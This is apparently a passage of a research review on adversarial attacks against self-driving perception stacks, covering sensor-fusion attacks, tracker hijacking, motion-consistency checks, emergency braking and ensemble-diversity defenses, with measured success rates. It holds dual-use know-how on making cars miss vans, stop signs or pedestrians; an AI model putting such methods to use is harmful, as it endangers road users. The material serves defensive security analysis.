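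The frames come from repeated approaches in two places the researchers chose, so they provide little evidence of how many other places would work, but an attacker can choose the place too. The system never detected the vehicle from more than 15 metres away, and detected it in 24% of frames in the last stretch, between 10 and 5 metres. When the researchers fed the results into Apollo's planning software, the car hit the vehicle in both scenes, although other layers, such as a separate emergency brake, might still react.

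### When a correct sensor doesn't help

An attacker can sometimes succeed without fooling every sensor. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked five camera-LiDAR systems by altering only the camera's input. They chose the camera because it is cheap to attack, even though LiDAR usually contributes more to detection in such systems.

All five systems use *feature-level fusion*, in which each sensor's network produces a set of numbers, called features, and a shared network combines the two sets before detecting objects. In the simplest version, each combined number is a weighted sum of camera and LiDAR features. If an attack changes one camera feature by Δ, every combined number changes by Δ times the corresponding weight, and the correct LiDAR features don't cancel that change.

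A printed pattern on the target object lowered the object's average detection score from 0.727 to 0.151. Two of the systems were also sensitive to patterns elsewhere in the scene, which lowered their mean average precision (a standard measure from 0 to 1 of how well a detector finds and locates objects) from 0.824 to 0.353. These figures are not attack success rates, because the system's threshold determines whether a score of 0.151 counts as a miss. But the drops are large for an attack that left the more informative sensor intact.

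In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues attacked camera-LiDAR fusion by falsifying only the LiDAR data. A box in a camera image shows an object's direction but not its distance. The region of space the box covers is a pyramid with its top cut off, called a *frustum*, and false LiDAR points anywhere inside it agree with the camera's detection. A check that the two sensors' boxes overlap can therefore pass even if the LiDAR puts the object at the wrong distance, which is why Khan and colleagues describe this frustum attack as harder to detect. The attack doesn't require knowledge of the system's internals, but unlike a printed pattern, it requires laser equipment.

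Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each sensor matters to a fusion system by changing properties that mainly affect one sensor and recording how much the final confidence changed. In a system that combines each sensor's finished detections, the three sensors had similar influence, with 37% for LiDAR, 35% for the camera and 28% for radar. Systems that mix features, or use one sensor to select which parts of the others' data to examine, often depended much more on one sensor than another. LiDAR accounted for 81% of the influence in one camera-LiDAR system, and radar accounted for 99% in one camera-radar system, so the camera there added little as a second layer of defense.

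*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite imbalance in systems that combine camera and radar. The study tested two object detectors and three distance estimators, disturbing one sensor at a time, with blur or lens distortion for the camera and missing, displaced or invented points for the radar. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered the precision of the two detectors by less than 3%, while the mildest of three levels of vertical motion blur lowered it by 20% and 14%. The same blur more than tripled the average error of one distance estimator and raised the error of the other two by between 37% and 104%.

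The blur may have done more damage than the overall detection figures show. Under most kinds of blur, both detectors' precision levelled off at about a quarter below normal at the strongest settings. But the researchers blurred only the front camera, one of six on the cars that recorded the data. Most of the remaining precision may therefore come from the other five cameras, and the detectors may have found little in front of the car.

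Zhou and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the systems' design. Typically, the camera network proposes objects, and the software keeps only the radar points that match a proposal. This discards most corrupted radar points before they can do harm, but it may also discard a correct radar echo from an object that the camera missed. A system that performs almost as well without its radar data can't get much protection from them. None of these disturbances was optimized against the systems, so the figures apply to a static attacker, and no test disturbed both sensors at once.

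A network that combines features from several sensors makes a single decision, so it counts as one layer of the stack and has no separate miss rates to multiply.

### Multiplying miss rates measured under attack

*Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports miss rates for two detectors, one that uses only the camera and one that fuses camera and LiDAR. It gives the rates for each detector separately and for both together, with and without an attack, so readers can check where multiplying the separate rates goes wrong.

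In their attack, a language model repeatedly edits a written description of a pedestrian, and other software turns each description into a three-dimensional figure. The researchers insert the figure into recorded scenes from nuScenes, another public collection of drives, and run both detectors from four viewing angles. The language model receives the detectors' confidence scores but no information about their internals. The attack keeps an edit only if it lowers a loss, which includes how far each detector's score is above its detection threshold. Once a detector misses the figure, lowering its score further doesn't reduce that part of the loss. Other terms keep the figure looking like a normal pedestrian and penalize attacks that work from only some angles.

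| Pedestrian figure | Camera detector misses | Fusion detector misses | Product | Both miss | Dependence factor *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 5% | 20% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| Random edits | 14.1% | 35% | 4.9% | 13.9% | 2.8 |
| Attack on the camera detector only | 78% | 23% | 17.9% | 20.3% | 1.1 |
| Attack on the fusion detector only | 15% | 87% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 1.0 |
| Joint attack | 68% | 96% | 65.3% | 64% | 1.0 |

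The joint attack raises the rate at which both detectors miss a pedestrian from 1% to 64% by raising each detector's own miss rate. Under attack, those individual rates are 68% and 96%. Their product is 65%, so *c* is still about 1. An engineer who had only the figures for unaltered pedestrians would see that the product matches the measured joint rate and conclude that the detectors fail independently and will both miss a pedestrian 1% of the time. Under attack, that estimate is 64 times too low because it uses the miss rates for unaltered pedestrians.

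Neither match is good evidence that the detectors are independent. Li and colleagues tested 50 moments from ten scenes, with four views of each, so a joint miss rate of 1% is only about two views out of 200. That is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Under the joint attack, if one detector misses 68% of views and the other 96%, the share of views that both miss must be between 64% and 68%, so the product would be close to the joint miss rate even if the detectors were not independent.

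Zhu and colleagues also ran a weaker search, a genetic algorithm, on the KITTI scenes, which gives a better test of whether the sensors fail independently. Its attacks made the LiDAR miss 67% of vehicles, the camera 79% and the radar 65%. With those rates, the share missed by all three could have been anywhere from 11% to 65%. Independent failures would put it at 34%, the product of the three rates, and the measured share was also 34%. This is one result from 100 scenes with simulated radar, but it suggests that different sensors can fail almost independently even under attack. That gives little protection, though, since the stronger search raised the joint rate to 94% with the same three sensors.

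The random edits in Li and colleagues' table show the opposite problem. Nobody optimized these figures against the detectors, yet both detectors missed the same figure almost three times as often as the product of their separate miss rates predicts. When the camera detector missed a figure, the fusion detector also missed it about 99% of the time. When the camera detector found the figure, the fusion detector missed it about 25% of the time, not much more than the 20% for unaltered pedestrians. Most random edits probably did little, while a few produced figures so odd that neither detector recognized them. By Li and colleagues' measure, the randomly edited figures were much less like normal pedestrians than those from the joint attack. This is the effect Eckhardt and Lee described for difficult inputs, which here are strange-looking pedestrians.

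The two detectors also share a camera, so any change in a figure's appearance reaches both. Li and colleagues did not test a LiDAR-only detector, so their results can't show how often a separate LiDAR layer would have caught what the camera missed. Sharing a camera did not make the detectors fail on the same attacks. An attack on the camera detector alone made it miss 78% of views but raised the fusion detector's miss rate only from 20% to 23%. The joint attack defeated both detectors, although a tester who saw only the results of the camera attack might reasonably have concluded that attacks don't transfer between them and that the pair is safe.

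Multiplying the miss rates from separate attacks on each detector does not give a valid bound here. The product of 78% and 87% is 68%, slightly above the measured 64%, but a valid bound needs each detector's worst-case miss rate. The attack aimed only at the fusion detector made it miss 87% of views, while the joint attack made it miss 96%.

A longer search would probably raise the success rate above 64%. The rate was 37% after 200 detector runs per figure, 46% after 400 and 64% at the limit of 800, with no sign of levelling off. When the researchers dropped the requirement that the figure look like a normal pedestrian, the rate rose to 80%.

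### How far these results reach

Most of these attacks require detailed knowledge of the perception system. Cao, Zhu, Cheng and their colleagues all assume white-box access. They justify this by citing open-source driving software and researchers who have reverse-engineered commercial systems. Li and colleagues' attacker needs only confidence scores, but must obtain them hundreds of times for each figure, which is hard to do from the roadside without a copy of the software.

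The attacks were also tailored to their surroundings. Cao and colleagues optimized a separate object for each KITTI scene, and Li and colleagues made a separate figure for each recorded moment. A success rate of 100% over 100 scenes therefore means that the search found a working object for each scene, not that one object worked in all of them. One scene is enough for an attacker who can choose the road and record it beforehand. An attacker who wanted to leave an object anywhere and stop any car would need much more than these experiments demonstrate. Cao and colleagues' objects did work over a range of distances, with average success rates above 95% at positions between 5 and 35 metres ahead of the car.

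None of these experiments attacked a robotaxi in service or a system like Mobileye's, which has separate camera and radar-LiDAR subsystems. The closest is Zhu and colleagues' road test, in which the vehicle counted as detected if any one of three separate sensors reported it. The test used standard published camera and LiDAR networks. Commercial networks may be harder to fool, so the 90% success rate may not apply to them, though there is no published reason to think they are immune.

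Li and colleagues list the 2021 attack in a comparison with a joint success rate of only 20.9%, far below the 91% or more that Cao and colleagues measured. Newer detectors may resist the attack better, but the comparison isn't good evidence that it has stopped working, because the figures are inconsistent. The same attack has a success rate of 18.6% against the camera detector, and an attack can't fool both detectors more often than it fools one of them. Another attack in the comparison has the same problem, with 12.5% for the camera detector and 16.3% for both. Li and colleagues also say that the older methods are not directly comparable with theirs, and they don't explain how they ran them. The low figure is still a reason to repeat the 2021 experiment on current detectors.

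Almost all of these experiments concern hiding attacks. To create a ghost, an attacker has to make the sensors detect the same nonexistent object. Khan and colleagues simulated this by adding a picture of a pedestrian to camera images and a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR data at the same position. They did not build the equipment to project such signals at a moving car, and they say their simulation only tests how fusion software would respond if someone managed to project them.

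Researchers have studied joint attacks much less than attacks on single sensors. Khan and colleagues found that only seven of the 48 studies in their review attacked fusion systems, and several of those disturbed just one sensor. Only 15 of the 48 included real-world tests. They blame the cost of test vehicles and equipment, the difficulty of attacking several sensors at once, and the fact that academics rarely have access to commercial fusion software. Khan and colleagues also found that researchers who break a single sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing whether it would have stopped their attack.

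## Do tracking, consistency checks and emergency braking catch what the detectors miss?

A detector that misses the van in one camera frame can still detect it in the next, a thirtieth of a second later. The attack success rates in the previous section mostly measure detector misses. Whether the car hits the van also depends on the tracker, any check that compares outputs, and emergency braking.

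### How a tracker bridges missed frames

A tracker keeps a record, called a track, of each object's position and velocity. For every new frame, it predicts where the object should be and looks for a detection that overlaps the predicted box. If it finds one, it corrects the track, usually with a *Kalman filter*, a standard formula for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement. If it finds none, it keeps moving the track at the object's last estimated velocity.

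*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the two thresholds that control tracking. The tracker starts a track only after several detections in a row, which filters out brief false detections, and deletes it only after a run of misses. For a camera with 30 frames per second, the paper cites a recommendation of 6 frames to start a track and 60 to delete it. Sixty frames last two seconds, so a track established when the van is 80 metres away would outlast the 1.8 seconds the car has to react. Vehicle software may delete tracks much sooner. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Apollo deletes a track after six missed frames. At 30 frames per second, the car covers four metres in that time.

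A tracker would multiply protection over time if the detector's misses were independent from frame to frame. Suppose a printed pattern makes the camera network miss the van in 90% of frames, and the tracker deletes a track after ten misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the probability of 60 in a row would be about 0.2%. This calculation multiplies failure rates across frames, just as the earlier one did across sensors.

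The misses aren't independent, though, because the same pattern causes all of them, and consecutive frames show the van from nearly the same distance and angle, in nearly the same light. In the extreme case, the pattern works in every frame on nine approaches out of ten and in no frame on the tenth, when low sun washes it out. The network still misses the van in 90% of frames, but ten misses in a row and 60 in a row both have a probability of 90%. The longer memory therefore adds no protection, although assuming independence makes it look far safer. The dependence factor *c* is 2.6 for ten frames and about 500 for 60.

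Even if misses are independent, 35% understates the risk because it applies to one particular run of ten frames. The chance of ten misses in a row at some point in one second of driving is 87%. Once the tracker has deleted the van, it is unlikely to start tracking it again. At a detection rate of 10%, the chance of detecting the van in all of any given six consecutive frames is one in a million, so the threshold that filters out ghosts also filters out a real van. If the pattern works from the moment the van comes into view, the tracker may never start a track.

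Jia and colleagues estimate that an attack on the detector alone must work in more than 98% of frames to erase an object from a tracker with a 60-frame memory, and they knew of no attack that came close. That figure is only a rough guide, because the attack must cause 60 misses in a row. If misses were independent, a 98.3% success rate would produce such a run only 36% of the time, while an attack whose misses cluster could succeed with a much lower average rate.

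### Attacks on the tracker itself

An attacker who knows about the tracker doesn't need to suppress detections for 60 frames. In the attack that Jia and colleagues call *tracker hijacking*, the pattern briefly removes the real box around a vehicle and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The false box must overlap the predicted position enough for the tracker to accept it as the same vehicle, but lie far enough away that the tracker infers sideways motion and predicts that the vehicle is leaving the lane. When the detector detects the vehicle correctly again, the box no longer matches the track, so the tracker treats the vehicle as a new object and waits several frames before tracking it.

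On 20 clips of recorded driving, attacking three frames in a row succeeded nearly every time, whereas merely erasing the box for three frames succeeded at most 25% of the time. An attack counted as a success if the real box no longer matched any track when the attack ended, which is far from showing that the car would crash. A car at 20 metres per second travels only four metres in the six frames it takes to start a new track, so the attacker has to time the attack well or keep it going.

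*ControlLoc*, a 2025 study by Ma, Wang and colleagues, found a bigger problem, which was that Jia's team had specified the false boxes by hand instead of making a detector output them. When Ma and colleagues used Jia's method to generate real patterns, the attack succeeded about 21% of the time on recorded video and never outdoors.

Their own attack first searches for the best place on the vehicle to put the pattern. It then works on one goal at a time, as in Bryniarski and colleagues' selective search. It changes the detection scores until the false box is the only one around the vehicle, then adjusts that box's position and shape. The attack succeeded in 98% of tests on recorded video against 16 combinations of detector and tracker, and needed fewer than three frames on average.

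For the outdoor tests, the researchers mounted a 32-inch screen on the back of a car and inserted four altered frames into an advertising video. The attack worked in 79% of clips overall, and in about 71% of those where the goal was to make an obstacle ahead seem to move out of the way. They then fed the measured displacements into a simulator with Apollo driving, and the car crashed in 72.5% of runs.

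This attack needs a screen and white-box access to the detector, because the pattern has to move the box in one frame and hide it in the next. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), however, describes static camouflage that creates false motion by exploiting the changing angle from which an approaching car views it. The box shifts were consistent enough over time to pass through the tracker and cause unnecessary braking. These attacks work through the camera, so a separate radar or LiDAR track could still show the vehicle's true position.

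### Does the object move like its label?

A track can also reveal that a detector has mislabeled an object. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues built PercepGuard, a check based on the fact that people and cars move differently through a camera image. A small neural network receives only the positions and sizes of the boxes in a track and estimates what kind of object would move that way. If its estimate differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It needs about five frames, which take 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second but took one second in the tests, where the videos had only five frames per second.

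In the main test, the attacker puts a patch on a car so that the detector labels it a person, which could make a following vehicle brake hard on a motorway. The static attacker tries only to change the label. The adaptive attacker also tries to make the boxes move and change shape as a person's would. These are the results for the largest patch:

| Attack | Detector gives the wrong label | PercepGuard then raises an alarm | Attack succeeds |
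| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static | 93% | 100% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 88% | 86% | 13% |
| Adaptive, PercepGuard also receives speeds | 89% | 99% | 0.6% |
| Adaptive, attacker also falsifies the speeds | 91% | 73% | 25% |

The second rate in each row is PercepGuard's failure rate in trials where the detector had already failed, so multiplying it by the detector's failure rate correctly gives the attack's success rate here. PercepGuard's rate rises from zero to 14% when the attacker plans for the check.

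The third and fourth rows come from a driving simulator and add two speeds, the car's own and the object's relative to it. The speeds help because a person-shaped box that stays in the same place in front of the car is plausible when the car is stationary, but not at 30 miles per hour, when no person could keep pace with it. To defeat this version, the attacker had to falsify the speed sensor and the LiDAR at the same time as the camera image.

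The adaptive figures are probably too low. The attack minimized a sum of two losses with fixed, equal weights, and the earlier examples showed that such a search can miss joint attacks. The result also depends heavily on how much of the image the attacker can alter. When the attacker could alter more than half of it, as a powerful projector might, the version without speeds caught 42% of attacks, while the version with speeds caught 97%.

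On real roads, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, including all the adaptive ones. It missed two in which both vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. However, the 40-inch screen on the lead vehicle was equivalent to the smallest patch in the simulations, which was also the size PercepGuard had handled best.

False alarms limit how a car can respond to the warnings. PercepGuard flagged about 5% of ordinary tracks in real footage. At that rate, a car that passes 200 objects in an hour would get around ten false alarms, and it could not safely brake hard for each one.

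Other researchers have had less success with PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a competing defense, tested it on 147 attacked sequences and reported an F1 score of 0.781. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Man and colleagues' own figures would give about 0.97 if half the sequences were normal. *FlyTrap* (2025) attacked cameras that follow a chosen target, a different task from driving. Its attack kept the boxes consistent over time, and the version of PercepGuard without speeds flagged only 2.8% of cases, below its false-alarm rate on normal objects.

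An attacker can also shift an object's box slightly without changing its label. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes such an attack, which PercepGuard detected in 4 of 400 scenes. Man and colleagues designed PercepGuard to catch wrong labels, so this attack falls outside its intended coverage. However, they also expected that false motion would be hard to keep consistent with a static patch, and the 2026 camouflage result makes that doubtful.

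The gap matters more for the broken-down van, because if the detector never reports the van, there is no track to check. *AD²* (2026) describes an attack detector that instead compares images from cameras with overlapping views and from successive moments, so it doesn't need the object to have a track.

### From missed frames to a missed stop

In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues measured how often fooling a detector makes a car do something wrong. They printed five published stop-sign attacks at full size, filmed the signs from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often each detector still found them. They then applied the same detection rates to a simulated car whose software consisted of a tracker, a lane-following planner and a controller. The most effective attack hid the sign 71% of the time, averaged over distance, but none of the five ever made the car run the sign at 25, 30 or 35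 miles per hour.

The 71% attack success rate overstates the attack's effect because it is an average over nine distance ranges, including those beyond 20 metres, where that detector missed unaltered signs too. By the same measure, an ordinary stop sign would have a success rate of 66%.

The other attacks failed near the distance at which the car had to start braking, about 15 metres at 30 miles per hour. Between 15 and 20 metres, one detector still found the attacked sign in 90% of frames, which was more than enough to maintain the track.

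Wang and colleagues then designed an attack for the whole system, called *SysAdv*. It concentrates on the distances between where the detector first finds a normal sign and where braking becomes too late. It also trains the pattern on a realistic mix of apparent sizes, since an approaching car records many frames in which the sign is small and few in which it is large. Against one detector, SysAdv raised the average share of missed frames from 41% to 62%, and the share of runs at 35 miles per hour in which the car failed to stop rose from zero to 100%. Across the detectors and speeds tested, the car failed to stop in about 70% of runs on average. SysAdv still worked in every run at 35 miles per hour when the tracker kept lost objects for 40 frames, probably because the detector had rarely found the sign often enough for the tracker to start a track.

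Trackers don't always stop attacks that weren't designed to beat them. An older T-shirt pattern, designed only to hide its wearer from a detector, caused collisions with a simulated pedestrian in 47% of runs. It got past the tracker because it already worked well at the distances where the car had to decide to brake. The SysAdv version raised the collision rate to 82%.

The simulation also favoured the tracker because it treated misses as independent, deciding at random in each frame whether the detector found the object. If a detector finds the sign in 90% of frames, the probability of six independent misses in a row is one in a million. Real misses come in clusters, so the zeros for the older attacks may not hold in a more realistic test.

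### Commercial cars that store signs

Largely the same team later tested commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four recent models from major brands past stop and speed-limit signs carrying three published hiding attacks. They had no access to the cars' software, so they built each attack against two public detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars. Of the 30 combinations they tried, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of about 52% for transfer in the original papers.

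They suggest that memory is a major reason. Three of the four cars still had a sign stored a minute after the researchers removed it, even when it had been shown for as little as one second. These cars cleared the sign only after passing its location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach, because one second of detection is enough to defeat it.

The cars' individual results don't fit this explanation well. Both successful attacks fooled a car that had the memory, while all six attacks failed on the one car without it. The simpler explanation is that most of the patterns didn't transfer to the cars' networks. If so, an attacker with a copy of the software might do much better. The researchers also drove at only 5 miles per hour, in bright sunshine. An older study, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), did consistently fool one commercial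 system in ordinary driving conditions.

To estimate how memory would affect white-box attacks, Wang and colleagues divided the approach to the sign into stretches and multiplied each attack's success rates across them. Three attacks that hid the sign in 57%, 87% and 48% of frames on average had estimated success rates of 7%, 45% and 5%. This calculation assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the others. But the same pattern causes the misses in every stretch, and on a day when the light suits the pattern, it is likely to work in several of them. The true success rates are therefore probably higher than the estimates.

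### Emergency braking as the last layer

A missed stop sign gives emergency braking nothing to react to until another road user is in the way. For the van, it could prevent the crash even if every other layer has failed. How much an attacker has to add depends on the signal that triggers it:

| What can trigger the brakes | What the attacker must add |
| --- | --- |
| The camera network that the main stack uses | Nothing |
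| A second network on the same camera | A pattern that fools both networks |
| Radar or LiDAR, if the camera confirms the object | Nothing, as long as the camera misses the van |
| Radar or LiDAR alone | A way to hide the van from that sensor too |

The third arrangement prevents braking for metal plates and other harmless echoes, but it lets a camera attack block a correct radar signal. The last arrangement gives the most protection against hiding attacks and causes the most false braking. Even then, an attacker can hide a vehicle from radar as well, as Zhu and colleagues' objects show.

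OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, uses one camera network to find lanes, locate the vehicle ahead and help plan the car's motion. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, altered the image of the vehicle ahead in recorded drives. When that vehicle was within 20 metres, random noise changed the network's distance estimate by 0.3 metres on average, and an optimized attack changed it by 34 metres. An emergency brake that used this estimate would fail along with everything else that depends on it.

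Randomly resizing or shifting the image reduced the 34-metre error to 5 metres. But for vehicles 60 to 80 metres ahead, the same defense caused an average error of 24 metres when the only disturbance in the image was random noise. These tests measured distances and did not let the errors affect a moving car, so they don't show how many crashes the errors would cause.

Wang and colleagues simulated stop-sign attacks at two braking rates. At 35 miles per hour, braking at 6 metres per second squared instead of 3.4 shortens the stopping distance from about 36 metres to 20, so the car can wait until it is closer to the sign, where the detector has a better view. With Apollo's tracker settings, the harder braking cut an older attack's success rate from 20% to zero. SysAdv succeeded in every run at both braking rates.

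Late braking can still reduce the harm. Zhu and colleagues' system never detected the attacked vehicle from more than 15 metres away. If the car approaching the van started to brake at that distance, at 9 metres per second squared and with no delay, it would hit the van at about 41 km/h instead of 72. The attack would still succeed if its goal was a collision, but the impact would have a third of the energy.

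Approval and consumer tests of emergency braking use standard vehicle and pedestrian targets, so they measure how often the brakes fail for obstacles that look normal. Those failure rates are of little use for predicting how often the brakes would fail for a disguised obstacle. Multiplying them by the success rate of an attack on the detectors would assume that a disguised van is no harder to detect than a standard target.

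### What the later layers take away from an attacker

The stop-sign simulations allow the clearest comparison between static and adaptive attackers. At the distances that mattered, the older, static attacks hid the sign in about 31% of frames, and the car never ran it. SysAdv, the adaptive attack, hid the sign in about 69% of frames, and the car failed to stop in about 70% of runs. The tracker therefore removed the whole effect of the static attacks but almost none of the effect of the adaptive one. The T-shirt pattern suggests that even the tracker's success against static attacks depends on the attack.

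PercepGuard did better in its designers' tests, cutting an adaptive attacker's success from 88% to 13%, and to below 1% when it also used speed data. This is probably because a pattern on a vehicle can change the boxes that the detector passes to the tracker, but not how fast the approaching car is moving. An emergency brake with its own radar is similarly hard to fool with a printed pattern, but not with an object that also deflects the radar echo.

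## Which designs make it harder for layers to fail together?

A designer who claims that several layers won't fail together under attack needs a reason why one attack can't defeat them all. That reason might be the physics of the sensors, the way the networks were trained, a random choice the attacker can't predict, or a mathematical proof.

### Sensors that are hard to fool at the same time

Zhu and colleagues describe what it would take to combine separate known attacks on camera, LiDAR and radar. The attacker would have to put stickers on the target vehicle, hover several drones at exact positions around it, and aim a transmitter at the victim's radar. Some of the known radar attacks must match the radar's timing to within less than a nanosecond, and others need a transmitter at a fixed angle and distance. In the experiments behind these radar attacks, researchers connected the transmitter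 to the victim's radar with a cable or kept both stationary. Doing all this at once on a road, for long enough to matter, is close to impossible, so using several sensors does make it harder for an attacker who combines separate attacks to fool them all.

Using different types of sensor does not prevent them from failing together when one passive object can disrupt the camera, radar and LiDAR. Zhu and colleagues made such an object by covering a piece of cardboard with metal foil and a colour patch. The tilted foil reflects the radar's signal away from the receiver, the patch disturbs the camera image, and the board's position disturbs the LiDAR points. The attack needs no transmitter or precise timing. Besides flying the boards on drones, the researchers mounted them on the target vehicle as a roof sign and drove a test car towards it from 30 metres to 5. LiDAR detected the vehicle in 6%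 of 138 frames, the camera in 1% and the radar in none. Without the sign, the rates were 92%, 100% and 100%.

A physical argument can also hold for one method of attack but not another. Other researchers had hidden objects from radar with a material that absorbs frequencies between 18 and 40 gigahertz. An engineer who knew only of that material could correctly conclude that it wouldn't hide a van from Apollo's radar, which operates at 77 gigahertz. But the same argument doesn't rule out foil, which reflects at all of these frequencies.

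The argument that layers won't fail together is strongest when it rests on something the attacker's object can't change, such as the speed data PercepGuard uses. It is also harder to make a fake object appear in several sensors than to hide a real one from them. A pedestrian projected onto the road returns no radar echo, so the attacker would have to add one at the right distance and moment. To hide a van, the attacker only has to push each sensor's signal below a threshold. But a system benefits from this difference only if it ignores objects reported by a single sensor, and under that rule an attacker can hide the van by fooling one sensor.

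Retraining can add some of the robustness that physics doesn't provide. Zhu and colleagues looked for the positions around 6,851 vehicles where an added object most disrupted the perception model, then retrained the model to be less sensitive to objects in those positions. The attack's success rate fell from 94% to 50%, with no loss of detection in normal scenes.

### Training networks to have different weaknesses

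Two layers that use the same camera can differ only in their networks. Networks trained on the same data tend to rely on the same subtle patterns, which is one reason attacks transfer between them. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained networks to rely on different patterns.

Their method starts with two images, say a cat and a truck. It alters the cat image slightly until one network's internal layers respond as they would to the truck, although a person still sees a cat. It then trains the other networks to label the altered image "cat". The networks take turns being the one used to alter the image, so each learns to ignore the signals that mislead the others.

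This nearly eliminated transfer. With three networks for CIFAR-10, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one network also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for an older diversity method. If a tester took 5% as the transfer rate and multiplied, an attack on one network would fool both of the others about 0.25% of the time. Yang and colleagues also attacked the whole ensemble, which averages the networks' outputs. The table gives the share of images labelled correctly when each pixel could change by about 8 of 255 brightness steps:

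| Training of the three networks | No attack | Attack transferred from ordinary networks | White-box attack on the ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | 48.2% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 81.4% | 75.3% | 44.1% |

DVERGE resists attackers without access to the networks while keeping accuracy high, as intended. However, such an attacker can reduce accuracy from 51.0% to 23.8% by training a copy with the same method. DVERGE provides almost no protection against white-box attacks at this budget. Yang and colleagues expected this, because the method spreads the weaknesses among the networks instead of removing them. Going from three networks to eight raised white-box accuracy from 2.2% to only 10.7%. Adding DVERGE to adversarial training lowered white-box accuracy, probably because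 the networks used part of their capacity on fragile but diverse patterns.

*TRS* (2021) explains why pushing the networks' gradients apart isn't enough. A gradient describes a network's response at one point. If it changes quickly from point to point, two networks can have perpendicular gradients at the original image and still both fail a short distance away. The paper proves an upper limit on how often one altered image makes two networks give the same chosen wrong label:

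P(both fooled) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − ε*B*(1 + √((1 + *S*)/2)) − βε²)

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the networks' average losses on ordinary images, ℓ is the lowest loss either assigns to the attacker's label on such images, ε is the attacker's budget, *B* is the largest gradient, *S* is the largest cosine between the two gradients, and β measures how fast the gradients change. The limit applies only while the denominator is positive, so it covers only small budgets. If φ is the angle between the gradients, the square root equals cos(φ/2). The joint push in the earlier two-layer example had length 1/cos(φ/2). Turning the gradients from parallel to perpendicular lowers the factor in brackets from 2 to 1.71, a modest gain that a large β can cancel.

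The TRS method therefore trains for both properties. It penalizes any nonzero cosine between the networks' gradients, and penalizes large gradients throughout a small region around each image. It aims for perpendicular gradients because networks with opposite gradients, though harder to attack, would contradict each other on ordinary images.

On MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, a TRS ensemble kept 93.0% accuracy under a 50-step white-box attack, compared with 69.2% for DVERGE. An ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients kept 0.0%. A different attack, which balances the size of the change against the attack's success instead of obeying a fixed per-pixel limit, reduced TRS to 23.3% accuracy at one setting and 1.4% at a stronger one. Its changes may exceed 0.1, so these results don't contradict the 93.0%, but TRS's accuracy depends heavily on the threat model.

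Diversity training can also mislead the tester. The usual attack on a randomized ensemble follows the average of the networks' gradients, and Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that training those gradients to differ weakens the attack. The measured robustness then rises even if the networks are no harder to fool.

*Learning from Peers* (2025) lists later methods with the same aim, which diversify outputs, gradients or internal features. *LOTOS* (2024) makes corresponding layers of different networks respond to different directions in their input. This noticeably reduced the transfer of attacks between them but made each network individually slightly less accurate and less robust. *LOTOS* tested whole ensembles with attacks built on separately trained networks, which provides useful evidence about an attacker without access to the ensemble, but not about a joint attack.

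Another option is to use the joint attack during training. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) compared adversarially training two networks separately and then averaging them with treating the pair as one model and training it on attacks against the average. They found that a pair trained as one model beat a single larger network with about as many parameters. They also found that the robustness gained from using an ensemble came from this joint training, so a stack of separately hardened parts misses the benefit.

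Training different models on labels from the same source can make them more vulnerable to the same attacks. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) count how many different attacks it takes to fool a given share of a pool of models, where a model counts as fooled if at least one of the attacks works on it. They trained 20 varied digit-reading networks on 240,000 images labeled by a single "teacher" network. The number of attacks needed to fool 85% of the pool dropped substantially, with no noticeable change in how easy each network was to fool separately. If a carmaker uses one large model to label the training data for several of its detectors, the detectors could develop shared weaknesses that testing each one separately would not reveal.

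### Choosing a layer at random

An attacker who can't predict which layer will make the decision has to prepare for all of them. How much this helps is a matter of game theory. Suppose a car has two detectors and uses one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and the attacker knows the odds but not the result. These are invented miss rates for three patterns on the van:

| Pattern | Detector A misses | Detector B misses | Coin toss between A and B | Both run, and either report counts |
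| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 55% | 18% |
| 2 | 30% | 80% | 55% | 24% |
| 3 | 70% | 65% | 67.5% | 45.5% |

If only patterns 1 and 2 exist, the attacker succeeds on 90% of approaches against a car that always uses A and 80% against one that always uses B. Choosing between them by coin toss reduces this to 55%, and no other odds do better. Pattern 3 works well against both detectors, though it is not the best attack on either. Once the attacker finds it, the car does best by using A about 27% of the time, and the attacker still succeeds on 66% of approaches. If some pattern fooled both detectors every time, randomizing would not help.

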